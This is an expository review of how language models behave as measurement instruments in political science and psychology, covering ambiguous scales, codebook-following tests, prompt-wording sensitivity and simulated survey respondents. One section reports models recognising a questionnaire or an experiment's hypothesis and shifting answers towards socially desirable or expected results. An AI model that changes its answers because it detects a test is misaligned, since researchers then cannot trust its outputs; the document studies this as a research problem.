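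It is easy to imagine how this could happen with Sanders. If "libertarian" means opposed to taxes and regulation, he is far from libertarian, but if it means protective of civil liberties, he is much closer. Suppose the economic reading gives scores centred on −6 and the civil-liberties reading gives scores centred on +4, each with a variance of 1. If a share $p$ of the replies uses the economic reading, the variance of all the scores is

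$$\text{Var} = 1 + p(1-p)(-6-4)^2 = 1 + 100\,p(1-p).$$

With an even split between the readings, the total variance is 26. If an explanation raises the share for the economic reading to 95%, it falls to 5.75. These invented numbers show that the total variance can shrink a lot while the model's uncertainty about Sanders himself stays the same, since the variance within each reading is still 1.

Averaging can also mislead. If the replies split evenly between the two meanings, the average is −1, which practically no single reply would give. After 1,000 replies its standard error would be only about 0.16, so the researcher would have a precise estimate of a number that fits neither meaning. If the political scientist asks for each populism score only once, she won't see the clusters.

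### What narrower scores show

The clusters are weak evidence that models infer what a prompter means, because any good predictor tends to give a narrower range of answers when given more relevant text. A model could match the words of the explanation to passages where people use "libertarian" in the same way, without estimating what this researcher wants.

Scores can also vary less for reasons unrelated to what the researcher meant. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) examines how models turn phrases such as "very unlikely" into percentages. Asking a model to explain its answer usually made its answers vary less, even though the request adds no information about what the phrase was supposed to mean. There were exceptions, such as when GPT-5.4-nano had to explain what "impossible" meant and its answers spread out, with some near zero, others at 50% and at least one at 90%.

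A better test would use two explanations of similar length, one for each sense of "libertarian". The scores should move to the matching cluster each time, and irrelevant text of the same length should leave both clusters in place. Even this result wouldn't rule out that the model is matching familiar usage, because both senses are common. To rule that out, the researcher has to use the word in an unusual sense, so that ordinary usage and the intended meaning predict different scores. Tests that give models altered definitions are designed to do this.

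Attia and Chudziak (2026) came across an example by accident in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*. They asked seven models how much emphasis Japanese and South Korean parties put on various issues, and compared the answers with the Manifesto Project's hand-coded data. The project's codebook limits the category "Economic Goals" to general economic statements that don't fit a more specific category, so a party with a detailed economic programme scores low on it. The models confidently rated the issue a core priority for such parties because they followed the everyday meaning of the name, as most people would without reading the codebook.

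Researchers can also try to measure uncertainty about the question's meaning directly. The method in *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) has a model generate possible clarifications of a request, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy across the groups without generating any answers. In the Sanders example, this entropy would fall from 1 bit to about 0.29 bits. Unlike the variance of the scores, it doesn't include uncertainty about Sanders, and it would detect an ambiguity even if both readings gave the same score. However, a model that can list two meanings isn't necessarily choosing between them when it produces a score.

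### Nine models and two regimes

Nobody appears to have repeated the "authoritarian–libertarian" test with current models, but Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, found a similar split between models. Nine models placed parties from the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to +10, including one for each party's stance towards the regime. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham overthrew Syria's Ba'athist government and now governs the country. Five models scored its stance at −10 or −9 and the other four scored it between +7 and +8, which would average about −2.

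The models' explanations gave the same facts but differed on whether "the regime" was the one the group had overthrown or the one it now led. Their prompts defined the scale but didn't settle which regime it meant. Gara then had three language models classify the reasons for disagreement in the 22 most divided cases on this scale, and they attributed 64% of the disagreement to interpretation. This is the clearest real example of the pattern in the invented numbers, although a model's explanation may not describe what led to its score.

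Definitions helped in other cases. One model gave the Israeli party Likud +4 for commitment to liberal democracy, apparently because the party takes part in elections, but changed this to −3 when given a definition that also counted conduct in power. Across 187 placements, the average gap between two of the models fell from 2.81 points without definitions to 2.50 with them, and the correlation between their scores rose from 0.81 to 0.89. Gara argues that an arbitrary push in one direction would have moved the scores without bringing the models closer together.

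That fairly answers the worry that the definitions only shifted the scores, but two models given the same extra text may well agree more even if both misunderstand it. Gara accepts that only outside evidence, such as human ratings, can show whether the models moved closer to the right answer, and the project doesn't have those ratings yet.

### Turning a judgement into a number

A model's scores can cluster even when the meaning of the question is clear. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had five open models score texts from 1 to 9 for fear of immigration, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in congressional hearings. The scores bunched around a few values. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. This tendency probably doesn't explain why explaining "libertarian" made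 the clusters disappear, but it is a reason not to treat every cluster as a separate interpretation of the question.

Pairwise comparisons, like those of Wu and colleagues, gave better measurements than simply asking for a score. Licht and colleagues found that a cheaper method did as well or better when the prompt included five examples. It averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each:

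$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{9} k\,P(k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{9} P(k)}$$

If a model gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 6 a probability of 0.4, the text's score is the weighted average, 7.2. This works well when the likely scores are close together. But if half the probability is on 2 because of one reading and half is on 8 because of another, the average is 5, and a reader can't detect the ambiguity from that number.

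The bunching distorts distances more than order. Without examples, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B ranked the advertisements about equally well (correlations of 0.89 and 0.91 with human judgements), but Llama's typical error was more than twice as large. Attia and Chudziak found an even bigger gap between order and level. Their models correctly named the party that put the most emphasis on an issue 58% of the time, compared with 22% for the best fixed guess. They placed a single party at the correct one of four levels only 22% of the time, compared with 38% for always answering "not a stated priority". With the coded levels in the prompt, accuracy rose to 96%, so the models could use the scale when the prompt supplied the facts.

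The choice of scale also affects the result. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as its range, moved the scores by about a tenth of the scale's length on average. It also moved about 20% of texts into a different third of the scale, for example from left to centre. Adding detailed criteria didn't help, which suggests that the problem is mostly in how models convert judgements into numbers, not in unclear instructions.

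Some of this sensitivity may still come from models inferring what the researcher means. Jo and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less likely to use the lower half of a scale when it ran from −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 10. People took −5 to mean the opposite of a quality, but 0 to mean its absence. The models were most sensitive to the choice of scale when rating toxicity, especially to whether the scale included negative numbers. Toxicity has no obvious opposite, so it is unclear what a researcher would mean by −5.

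Newer models do somewhat better at placing political actors. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated a study by Riccardo Di Leo and colleagues in which a model sees the names of two European parties and chooses the more right-wing one. Over eight election years, the average correlation with expert placements was 0.844 for GPT-6 Luna, compared with 0.772 for GPT-3.5 in the original study. They warn that the expert placements were public before the newer model's training, so the model may partly be recalling them.

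GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were also usually extreme. In 74% of the comparisons, it put the probability that one of the parties was further right below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 16% for the open model Qwen3.8-27B. With probabilities that extreme, a weighted average would differ little from the model's top answer. The researcher might also be unable to tell from the probabilities if the model had interpreted "right-wing" differently than they did.

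## Whether models code texts by the researcher's definitions

Political scientists usually define their terms in a codebook, which describes each category and gives rules for borderline cases. Codebooks are a good way to test whether models follow what a prompter means, because the prompt contains the intended meaning, which often differs from the everyday one.

Projects define the same word differently. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2025) give the example of the Crowd Counting Consortium, a project on US protests that excludes labour strikes, and CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events that counts strikes as protests. A model that applied the ordinary sense of "protest" would produce the same labels under both definitions, so the labels would be wrong for at least one of them.

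In the 2024 first version of their paper, Halterman and Keith say that researchers make the "universal label assumption" when they supply only a category name and rely on whatever the model learned about that name in training. The assumption fails for "liberal" in Australia, where the Liberal Party is centre-right and opposes labour unions. It could also fail for the political scientist's "populist", which even researchers use in several senses.

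### Finding a definition and applying it

Halterman and Keith collected three codebooks along with texts that human coders had labelled. The first covers political violence in Pakistan (12 categories), the second is the Consortium's (8 categories), and the third is the Manifesto Project's, for party manifestos (142 categories). They rewrote every entry in a standard format with a label, a definition, clarifications and, where available, examples. In the Pakistan codebook, a riot is a violent clash between groups or a crowd that turns violent, but neither side can be a state force. A mob beating up police officers therefore belongs under "violent political demonstration", although most people would call this a riot.

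In their simplest tests, the prompt contained the whole Pakistan codebook, followed by a definition or an example copied from it word for word, and the model had to return the matching label. Three of four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights did well. This shows that those three models could find the definitions in the prompt, but matching identical passages is much easier than applying a definition to a new text.

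Another test reversed or shuffled the codebook's entries. Their order doesn't affect what the categories mean, but all four models changed some of their labels. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) reports the same test on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using a 15-category scheme for political events. Reversing the entries in the most detailed codebook changed 21.2% of the labels, but accuracy only went from 0.619 to 0.625. These changes don't show that the models were relying on everyday meanings, because those don't depend on the order of the entries either.

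In a stricter test, Halterman and Keith added an arbitrary rule to the codebook saying that a category "does not apply if the document discusses an elephant". They also added "And we also support elephants" to some of the texts. They tested the model on all four combinations of original and altered codebook and text. It was supposed to reject the category only when the codebook contained the rule and the text mentioned elephants. Because the ordinary meaning of a category such as "riot" has nothing to do with elephants, a model can pass only by using the codebook.

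Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, the two models given this test, did poorly, partly because a model had to get all four combinations right and so also failed if it mislabelled the original text. A careful human coder might also wonder whether a passing mention of elephants counts as discussing them.

Mistral-7B made similar mistakes with real rules. It labelled a sentence in favour of education funding as support for welfare "or" education, although the entry for welfare explicitly excludes education. It also labelled one event a rally, apparently because the first sentence contained the word "rally", although the event clearly fitted the definition of a demonstration.

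### When the name and the definition disagree

Two further tests changed the category names. One replaced them with uninformative labels such as "LABEL_1", and the other attached each name to a different category's definition. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B did worse on both tests, which Halterman and Keith take as evidence that the models relied on the names.

The generic labels are weaker evidence of this than the swapped ones, because a human coder would probably also find "riot" easier to work with than "LABEL_7", even while following the definition carefully. When the names are swapped, a label's everyday meaning and its definition lead to different answers.

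He and colleagues report results for both tests. Their scheme separates events that people would ordinarily group together. An activist's hunger strike against the security forces should be labeled THREATEN when he announces it, PROTEST when he carries it out, and YIELD when he ends it after negotiations. The table shows the average results of the four models on 312 texts. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of texts given a label that should have it) with recall (the share of texts that should have a label that are given it).

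| Prompt | Accuracy, original names | F1, generic names | F1, swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short definitions | 0.612 | 0.566 | 0.105 |
| Detailed codebook | 0.619 | 0.519 | 0.081 |
| Detailed codebook, step-by-step reasoning | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.152 |
| One example per category, no full definitions | 0.454 | 0.152 | 0.064 |

With generic names, the models did far better when they had definitions than when they had only examples, so they could evidently use a definition when the name was no help. With swapped names, they mostly failed to use the definitions. In one case, the text said that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree, and the altered codebook defined AID as a threat. The correct answer was AID, but the model output THREATEN.

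He and colleagues caution that their swapped prompts were contradictory. They changed the names of the entries but not the general instructions or the mentions of other categories within definitions, so parts of the prompt still used PROTEST in its original sense. It is unclear how much of the low scores was due to this contradiction and how much to the familiar meanings of the names.

A low score on the test could also result from inferring the prompter's intention instead of ignoring it. Someone who receives a codebook in which "aid" means making threats could reasonably suspect a mistake, and might use the normal names because the researcher presumably wanted them. It would help to state in the prompt that the unusual names are deliberate, and to give human coders the same codebook, which He and colleagues did not do. A smaller change, such as excluding strikes from "protest", would look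 less like an error and be closer to what researchers need.

Both studies used fairly small models. Frontier models may well do better, as the large models did in Jerry Wei and colleagues' tests with reversed labels.

### What definitions and fine-tuning add

Even if models rely partly on category names, definitions can improve their labels. On all 1,033 texts in the main dataset used by He and colleagues, the average F1 was 0.457 with names alone, 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with the detailed codebook. Most of the gain came from distinguishing similar categories. When the models only had to decide whether an event was cooperation or conflict, they already scored 0.893 without a codebook.

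Halterman and Keith tested Mistral-7B with parts of the Pakistan codebook removed. It scored 0.53 with the full codebook, 0.20 with only names and definitions, and 0.29 with only names. Adding definitions to the names seems to have lowered the score. But the two shorter prompts also lacked a reminder of how to format the answer, and removing that reminder alone had lowered the full codebook's score to 0.42. Badly formatted answers could therefore explain some of the differences in score.

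They had hoped for scores above 0.7, but no untuned model reached that on any dataset. They then fine-tuned two models on examples consisting of the codebook, a text and the correct label. To save memory, they stored each model's weights at low precision and trained only a small set of additional weights.

| Dataset | Always the most common label | Llama-8B, before and after | Mistral-7B, before and after |
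|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 0.16 | 0.57 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.82 |
| US protests | 0.51 | 0.61 → 0.68 | 0.65 → 0.72 |
| Manifestos | 0.03 | 0.19 → not trained | 0.15 → 0.38 |

The large gain on the Pakistan data might satisfy a researcher who needs only those 12 categories, but it doesn't show that the model learned to follow codebooks. Every training example for a dataset included the same codebook, so a model could learn which texts get which labels and ignore the definitions. If the researcher later expanded the definition of riots to include clashes with the police, a model that had learned this way would keep applying the old rule. Repeating the elephant and swapped-name tests on the tuned models would help show whether they use the definitions, but the article's main text reports no such results.

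Fine-tuning also requires labelling thousands of texts by hand, which researchers use language models partly to avoid. The Pakistan training set had 20,978 texts, although Halterman and Keith note that the training error stopped falling after about a tenth of the examples.

### Right codes for the wrong reasons

A model can agree with human coders without applying the researcher's definition. In *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pita (2026) uses the term "shortcut" for one way this can happen, in which the model assigns a code because the text has a feature that tends to accompany the construct, without checking for what defines it. For example, texts that mention harm and suffering often express moral concern for the victim, but a clinical report of an injury can mention both without expressing that concern.

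Human coders can take the same shortcut. Pita cites a study by Sandra Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but only at about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both apparently took negative words as a sign of rejection, although such words weakly predicted attraction in these conversations. However, the raters were predicting an outcome rather than applying a codebook.

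Shortcuts can also create false findings. In another study Pita cites, Julian Ashwin and colleagues had four models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the 19 codes, the errors were related to characteristics of the people interviewed, such as whether they were refugees. Comparing refugees with hosts could then show a difference that comes only from the coding errors. Pita thinks the model was responding to features of the text that go along with refugee status, but Ashwin and colleagues didn't identify the mechanism.

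Pita's other concern is entanglement, meaning that the prompt is part of the measuring instrument, so rewording it can change what the instrument measures. The main example comes from moral foundations theory, which holds that people base moral judgements on a few basic concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. Pita reports that a model assigned "authority" 96% more often than people did, and 38% less often once the prompt included worked examples.

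The figures come from *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* (Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues, 2024), in which ChatGPT labeled 2,983 social media posts. The paper's discussion of the experiment gives neither number and refers to a supplementary table for the individual foundations. It reports similar gaps as changes in odds, so the 96% and 38% may be changes in odds too. That would make little difference for a rare category. If people assigned "authority" to 5% of posts, odds 96% higher would mean about 9.4% of posts, and odds 38% lower would mean about 3.2%.

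The reversal is weaker evidence of entanglement than it sounds. Worked examples add information about what the researcher counts as part of a category, so they should change the labels. A person who learned from examples that a category was narrower than they had thought might also start applying it too narrowly. ChatGPT's average F1 across the foundations also rose from 0.22 to 0.32 with the examples, so its labels became more accurate overall, though they were still poor.

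Pita also compares two studies of GPT-4. When the model answered a separate yes-or-no question about each foundation, it identified only about 15% of the comments that people had marked as "authority". When it was given all the foundations at once, it overused the label, and at least 80% of the comments it labelled "authority" were mislabelled. The wording may not be the only difference between the studies, but Pita notes that results for "care" stayed fairly stable across them. This suggests that the problem is specific to constructs like "authority".

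The accuracy figures in the first of those studies can be misleading. *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (2024), by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports accuracy of 0.90 to 0.98 for every foundation, mainly because most of the 16,123 comments didn't express any given one. A model that never used the label "authority" would also have scored high accuracy for that foundation.

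Pita proposes splitting a construct into simple questions. The model answers each question and quotes the words that support its answer, and the answers are then combined by an explicit rule. The political scientist could ask whether a speech describes the people as virtuous, whether it describes an elite as corrupt, and whether it sets one against the other. If the rule required a yes to all three, a speech that only promised tax cuts would not count as populist.

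This would make mistakes much easier to find, and the model would no longer have to work out what "populist" means to her. But the model could still take a shortcut on each of the smaller questions, and a supporting quotation doesn't prove that the quoted words determined the answer. Pita's paper doesn't test the method.

### Twenty versions of one question

Worked examples change a prompt's content as well as its wording. To study wording alone, *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) used ten formal and ten conversational prompts for each of two tasks. The prompts for each task were meant to be equivalent. The interpretive task was to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a location or a description. The factual task was to rate the truth of 1,200 political claims on a six-level scale. The models were GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-8B, set to avoid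 random variation.

Liu measures how often two prompts $p_i$ and $p_j$ lead to the same label across $N$ texts:

$$\text{PAR}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[p_i(x) = p_j(x)\bigr]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. Twenty prompts make 190 pairs, and Liu looks at the average agreement and how much it varies from pair to pair.

On the interpretive task, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the prompt, and Llama's from 39.2% to 75.6%. GPT-4o mini did best when told to examine the question's meaning and identify the type of answer expected, and worst when asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect.

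Liu found much more stable agreement on the factual task and concludes that models are more reliable when they can draw on knowledge. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Liu's measure for graded labels gives partial credit for near misses:

$$1 - \frac{|s_i(x) - s_j(x)|}{D}$$

Here $s_i(x)$ and $s_j(x)$ are the two grades and $D$ is the largest possible difference between them. If the grades under both prompts were drawn at random from six equally spaced values, the two prompts would still score about 0.61 on average. On the interpretive task, labels drawn at random from six categories would have an average agreement of only about 0.17. Some of the apparent stability may therefore come from the scoring.

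Taking the most common label from ten prompts reduced the variation in agreement by 90% and raised accuracy by about 9% on the interpretive task. This makes sense if the differences between prompts are noise.

### Changing the content and the wording separately

In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) tested content and wording together, using more recent models and codebooks that economists had written for human coders. One codebook defines when a chat message in an economic game counts as a promise. The other two classify messages by level of strategic thinking, a technical concept in which a level-1 player responds to someone who doesn't think strategically, a level-2 player responds to a level-1 player, and so on.

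They divided each codebook into parts and varied how much of each part the prompt contained:

- The instructions for assigning categories were either complete or reduced to one line per category.
- The description of the game was complete, shortened to one of two lengths, or absent.
- The theory, which only the strategic-thinking codebooks had, varied in the same way as the description of the game.
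- The worked examples were either present or absent.

They also varied the formatting, framing and wording of the shortest and fullest prompts. In total, they sent about 703,000 requests to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-nano and two Qwen 3.5 models with 397 billion and 9 billion parameters.

Prompts taken almost word for word from the codebooks produced 82 to 88% agreement with human coders across the three tasks. For promises, the choice of model mattered most, while for strategic thinking, the detail of the instructions mattered about as much as the model. Extra detail helped the larger models more and sometimes made the smaller ones worse. The parts of the codebook could partly replace one another, but having the model reason before answering didn't reliably make up for missing content.

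This pattern makes sense if models use definitions mainly when everyday language doesn't supply one. "Promise" is a common word, while "level 2" means about as little on its own as "LABEL_2". The results are good evidence that large current models can learn an unfamiliar category from a codebook, but weaker evidence about familiar words with unusual definitions, because a model could do well on promises by using the ordinary meaning. The 82 to 88% figure covers only messages on which two human coders agreed, which leaves out many of the borderline cases that codebook rules are for.

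Changes in formatting, framing and wording had no significant effect on GPT-5.4 and only marginal effects on GPT-5.4-nano. They affected the Qwen models more, but the same change could help in one case and hurt in another. Çelebi and Penczynski suggest that sensitivity to wording occurs mostly with vague prompts and small models. Liu's results fit this, since both of Liu's models were small and the two prompts described above listed the categories without defining them.

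### Two explanations for the effect of wording

When rewording a prompt changes a model's labels, the model may have failed to recognise that the two prompts mean the same thing. Alternatively, the prompts may differ slightly in meaning, and a careful reader would answer them differently. A political scientist might treat "How populist is this speech?" and "How populist is the speaker here?" as interchangeable, but the second question could lead a reader to consider the speaker's reputation.

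The effects of reordering a codebook clearly favour the first explanation. Reversing the entries doesn't change any definition, so the 21.2% of labels that changed can't reflect a difference in meaning. The evidence from Liu's prompts is less clear. The best and worst wordings for GPT-4o mini look equivalent, but neither specifies whether a question like "What is caffeine?" calls for an entity or a description. Small differences in phrasing could lead a reader to choose one or the other. If so, taking the most common answer would combine several interpretations instead of removing noise.

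Halterman and Keith point out in *What is a protest anyway?* that a vague category would lead human coders to ask for clarification, but a model can apply it without comment. The researcher may then never notice that she hasn't decided what she means by it.

The way to separate the two explanations is to give the same wordings to people. Each coder should see only one wording, so that they can't guess what the study is about, and several coders should label each text under each wording. For people and for the model, the researcher then calculates

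$$G = A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{different}},$$

where $A_{\text{same}}$ is the agreement between two sets of labels made with the same wording and $A_{\text{different}}$ is the agreement between sets made with different wordings. Subtracting in this way allows for the fact that people disagree even when they read the same instructions.

Suppose people's labels agree 85% of the time when the wording is the same and 84% when it differs, while the model's labels agree 98% and 75% of the time. People treat the wordings as equivalent ($G = 0.01$) and the model doesn't ($G = 0.23$), so the problem is in the model. If people's agreement also fell to about 65% across wordings, and their labels changed on the same texts and in the same direction as the model's, the wordings would probably differ in meaning.

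Neither Liu nor He and colleagues report a human comparison of this kind. Çelebi and Penczynski's design comes closer to separating the two explanations, because they tested changes in wording with both short and full instructions. If a full definition removes the effect of wording, the short prompt may have been ambiguous. The experiment would also need a version with irrelevant text as long as the definition, as with the explanations of "libertarian".

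## Simulated respondents and guesses about the study's purpose

When the political scientist asks a model to score a speech, she wants it to work out what she means by "populist". But if she asks it to fill in a survey as a 60-year-old farmer would, it can infer too much. The farmer doesn't know what she hopes to find, while the model might guess it from the questions and give the answer that suits her study instead of the one the farmer would give.

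*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes the usual set-up as a prompt containing a description of the person to simulate, a stimulus such as a vignette (a short description of a situation), and the questionnaire.

### When people guess the purpose

Psychologists have the same problem with human participants. Demand characteristics are cues in an experiment that let participants guess its purpose, which may lead them to behave as they think the researcher expects. Martin Orne made the idea well known in the 1960s. *Demand Characteristics in UX Research* quotes his argument that participants inevitably form some hypothesis about what an experiment is for. Researchers therefore usually keep participants "blind" by not telling them the hypothesis or what other participants see.

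Participants who guess a study's purpose may try to confirm the hypothesis, or occasionally to spoil it. Others worry about how they will look and give the answer that seems most respectable. This is called social desirability bias, and participants can show it without guessing the hypothesis, since they only need to feel judged.

A correct guess may also have no effect on behaviour. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* describes tests on 2,254 people, some of whom were told the hypothesis. Learning it changed what they believed the study was about but not how they behaved. A review by economists, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. A model, too, may recognise a study's purpose without changing its answers because of it, which is the difference between claims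 (b) and (c).

### Twenty questions at once

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. The models rated each item from 1 to 5. The researchers varied the number of items per prompt from 1 to 20 and started a new session for each batch.

When GPT-4 received 20 items at once instead of one, its average score for conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20, and its score for neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Scores on all five traits moved in the direction people admire, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations.

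GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality test from five random items more than 90% of the time. When GPT-4 saw only one item, telling it that it was taking such a test made its answers more desirable, by about as much as showing it five items together did. This is good evidence that recognising the test changed the answers, because the item was the same whether or not GPT-4 was told about the test.

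Recognition is probably only part of the explanation. GPT-3.5 recognised the test only 45% of the time, but its scores still moved by 0.48 standard deviations when it saw 10 items instead of 1, not far below the 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4's scores on single items were close to 3, the midpoint. A model that agrees with everything would score near 3 too, because the questionnaire includes statements both for and against each trait. Part of the change in scores may have come from GPT-4's answers becoming more consistent with each other as it saw more items.

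O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Large Language Models Completing Health Screening Questionnaires*, found a similar pattern in four later OpenAI models. The models reported fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety when they saw a whole questionnaire than when they saw one item at a time, with differences of up to 1.3 human standard deviations. Researchers use health questionnaires to get accurate answers, so if these models recognised the situation, they used that information in a way that didn't serve that purpose.

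### Recognising a classic experiment

In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could guess the hypotheses of published studies that simulate interactions between several model "agents". They showed five models the instructions from 34 of these studies and asked what each simulation was about. The models were right 47.6% of the time. But asking the question prompts a model to look for a purpose, which it may not do when it is only playing a participant.

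Their repeat of an experiment on Fritz Heider's balance theory is stronger evidence. The theory holds that relationships among three people tend towards balanced patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. The original prompts told the agents who was whose friend or enemy, and 60.7% of the outcomes were balanced. When the agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, the share fell to 34.4%. With the original prompts, agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning.

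The new version was also harder, since an agent can misread a conversation. Zhou and colleagues partly answer this objection by testing the changes separately. Making the agents interact had almost no effect by itself, but hiding the purpose was associated with a 26% reduction in balanced outcomes.

Researchers can hide a study's purpose from human respondents by varying many details at once. In a factorial survey experiment, each respondent rates a few vignettes whose details vary at random, so respondents can't easily tell which detail the researcher cares about. A regression then estimates the effect of each detail. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) ran four such experiments with about 500 people each and gave the same vignettes to 11 models.

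In one experiment, respondents imagined being a landlord and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to invite an applicant to a viewing. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who weren't trans. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B rated them 0.18 points lower, but the instruction-tuned version rated them 0.05 points higher. The tuned models still tended to choose stereotyped answers in a separate multiple-choice test, so they did not favour disadvantaged groups in general.

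Weeber and colleagues suggest that tuning taught models to respond favourably to words such as "trans". That fits the results for Llama, but the base version of Mistral-7B also rated trans women 0.17 points higher, a slightly larger difference than in its tuned version. Even if they are right, a model may respond to a word without inferring the study's purpose. In that case, disguising the purpose wouldn't help, because the word would still be in the vignette.

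### A price that changes the whole shop

A model can also distort an experiment by filling in details that the prompt leaves out. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o-mini to act as a grocery store customer deciding whether to buy a product. They tested 40 products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the normal price. They also surveyed about 1,000 people on the same products.

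People bought less as the price rose. The model's simulated purchases first rose with the price and then fell, even after Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero. When they asked the model to fill in other details of the scene, it gave higher prices for a competing product and for the customer's last purchase if the product's own price was higher.

In an experiment on prices, those details are supposed to stay the same. Let $D$ be the product's price and $U$ the price of its rival, and suppose that the percentage of customers who buy is

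$$Y = a - bD + cU.$$

With the rival's price fixed, each extra dollar changes sales by $-b$. But if the model assumes that the rival's price rises by $k$ dollars for each dollar on the product, the simulated change is

$$-b + ck.$$

With hypothetical values of $b = 10$ and $c = 8$, the true effect of a one-dollar increase is a loss of 10 percentage points. If the model's answers also reflect a one-dollar rise in the rival's price ($k = 1$), they show a loss of only 2 points, and with $k = 1.5$ they show a gain of 2. This is confounding, in which something else that affects the outcome changes along with the treatment. Random assignment prevents this with people, because a price drawn at random can't alter what they paid last month. But the model makes up a simulated customer's past, so the price in the prompt can alter it.

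Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous prompt. It could refer to what customers do when a researcher sets the price, written $P(Y \mid do(D))$, or to what they do when they happen to find that price in a shop, $P(Y \mid D)$. The two questions have different answers, so no model can answer both correctly from the same text. The model's assumptions are reasonable for the second question, since an expensive cola often means an expensive shop, but the researcher meant the first.

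Stating the missing details is an obvious solution, but it created a new problem. When the prompt gave the competing product's price, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the rival, whereas real shoppers often don't check the rival's price. In another test, adding details about each customer reduced the model's errors at first and then increased them.

Revealing the design worked better. The new prompt said that the price was random, gave its range, and explained that the customer saw only one price and didn't know about the randomisation. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the probability of buying fell from 0.532 to 0.397, and every other model tested also improved. But the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behaviour, which may account for some of the improvement. An average error of 0.397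 is still very large for a probability.

### Answers that follow the letter A

All of this assumes that models respond to what a question is about, and sometimes they barely do. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from a large US census survey. They measured each model's preference for the option labelled "A" as

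$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k},$$

where $k$ is the number of options and $P(\text{A})$ is the average probability of choosing "A" when the answers appear in random order. A model that chooses "A" 80% of the time on a two-option question has an A-bias of 0.3. If "male" comes first, it seems to represent a population that is 80% male. If "female" comes first, the same model seems to represent one that is 80% female.

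Every model substantially favored the answer labeled "A". Averaging over the possible answer orders removed this effect, but the base models' answers were then split almost evenly on almost every question. An even split is about right for sex but badly wrong for whether someone has given birth in the past year, where it would mean half of those asked had. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but only the largest showed signs of moving closer to the census after tuning.

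These results probably understate how well models can simulate respondents. The standard prompt described no particular person, so the models had nobody to imitate. The scores came from the probabilities of the option letters, a method that Hua and colleagues found can exaggerate sensitivity to format. The models are also old.

Lin (2027) reviews similar cases in *From Prompts to Constructs*. Gupta and colleagues found that a model's personality profile depended on whether the answer options were labeled with letters or numbers and on which end of the scale came first. Oh and Demberg found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences in moral dilemmas. As with equivalent prompts in text coding, these changes should not have affected the answers.

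### Two failures in one study

A model can guess the researcher's hypothesis and favour the answer labelled "A" in the same experiment. Suppose that 40% of voters support a politician after reading a neutral speech and 45% after a populist one, so the true effect is 5 points. A political scientist runs the experiment on a model that adds 20 points to whichever answer is labelled "A". The model also guesses that she expects the populist speech to increase support, and adds 10 points to support after that speech.

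| | Neutral speech | Populist speech | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real voters | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| Model, "support" is A | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Model, "support" is B | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| Average of both orders | 40% | 55% | 15 points |

Averaging over the two orders corrects the result for the neutral speech but leaves the effect three times too large. Both orders also give the same estimate of the effect, which might falsely reassure her.

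The remedies also conflict. It makes sense to explain a question more fully if a model gives too little weight to its meaning, but less fully if the model guesses too much about the study. Lin describes a version of this trade-off for attitudes to risk. Without a clear task, a model may calculate which gamble pays best on average, when the researcher wanted to measure its willingness to take risks. With a very explicit task, the researcher may only be measuring how well the model follows instructions.

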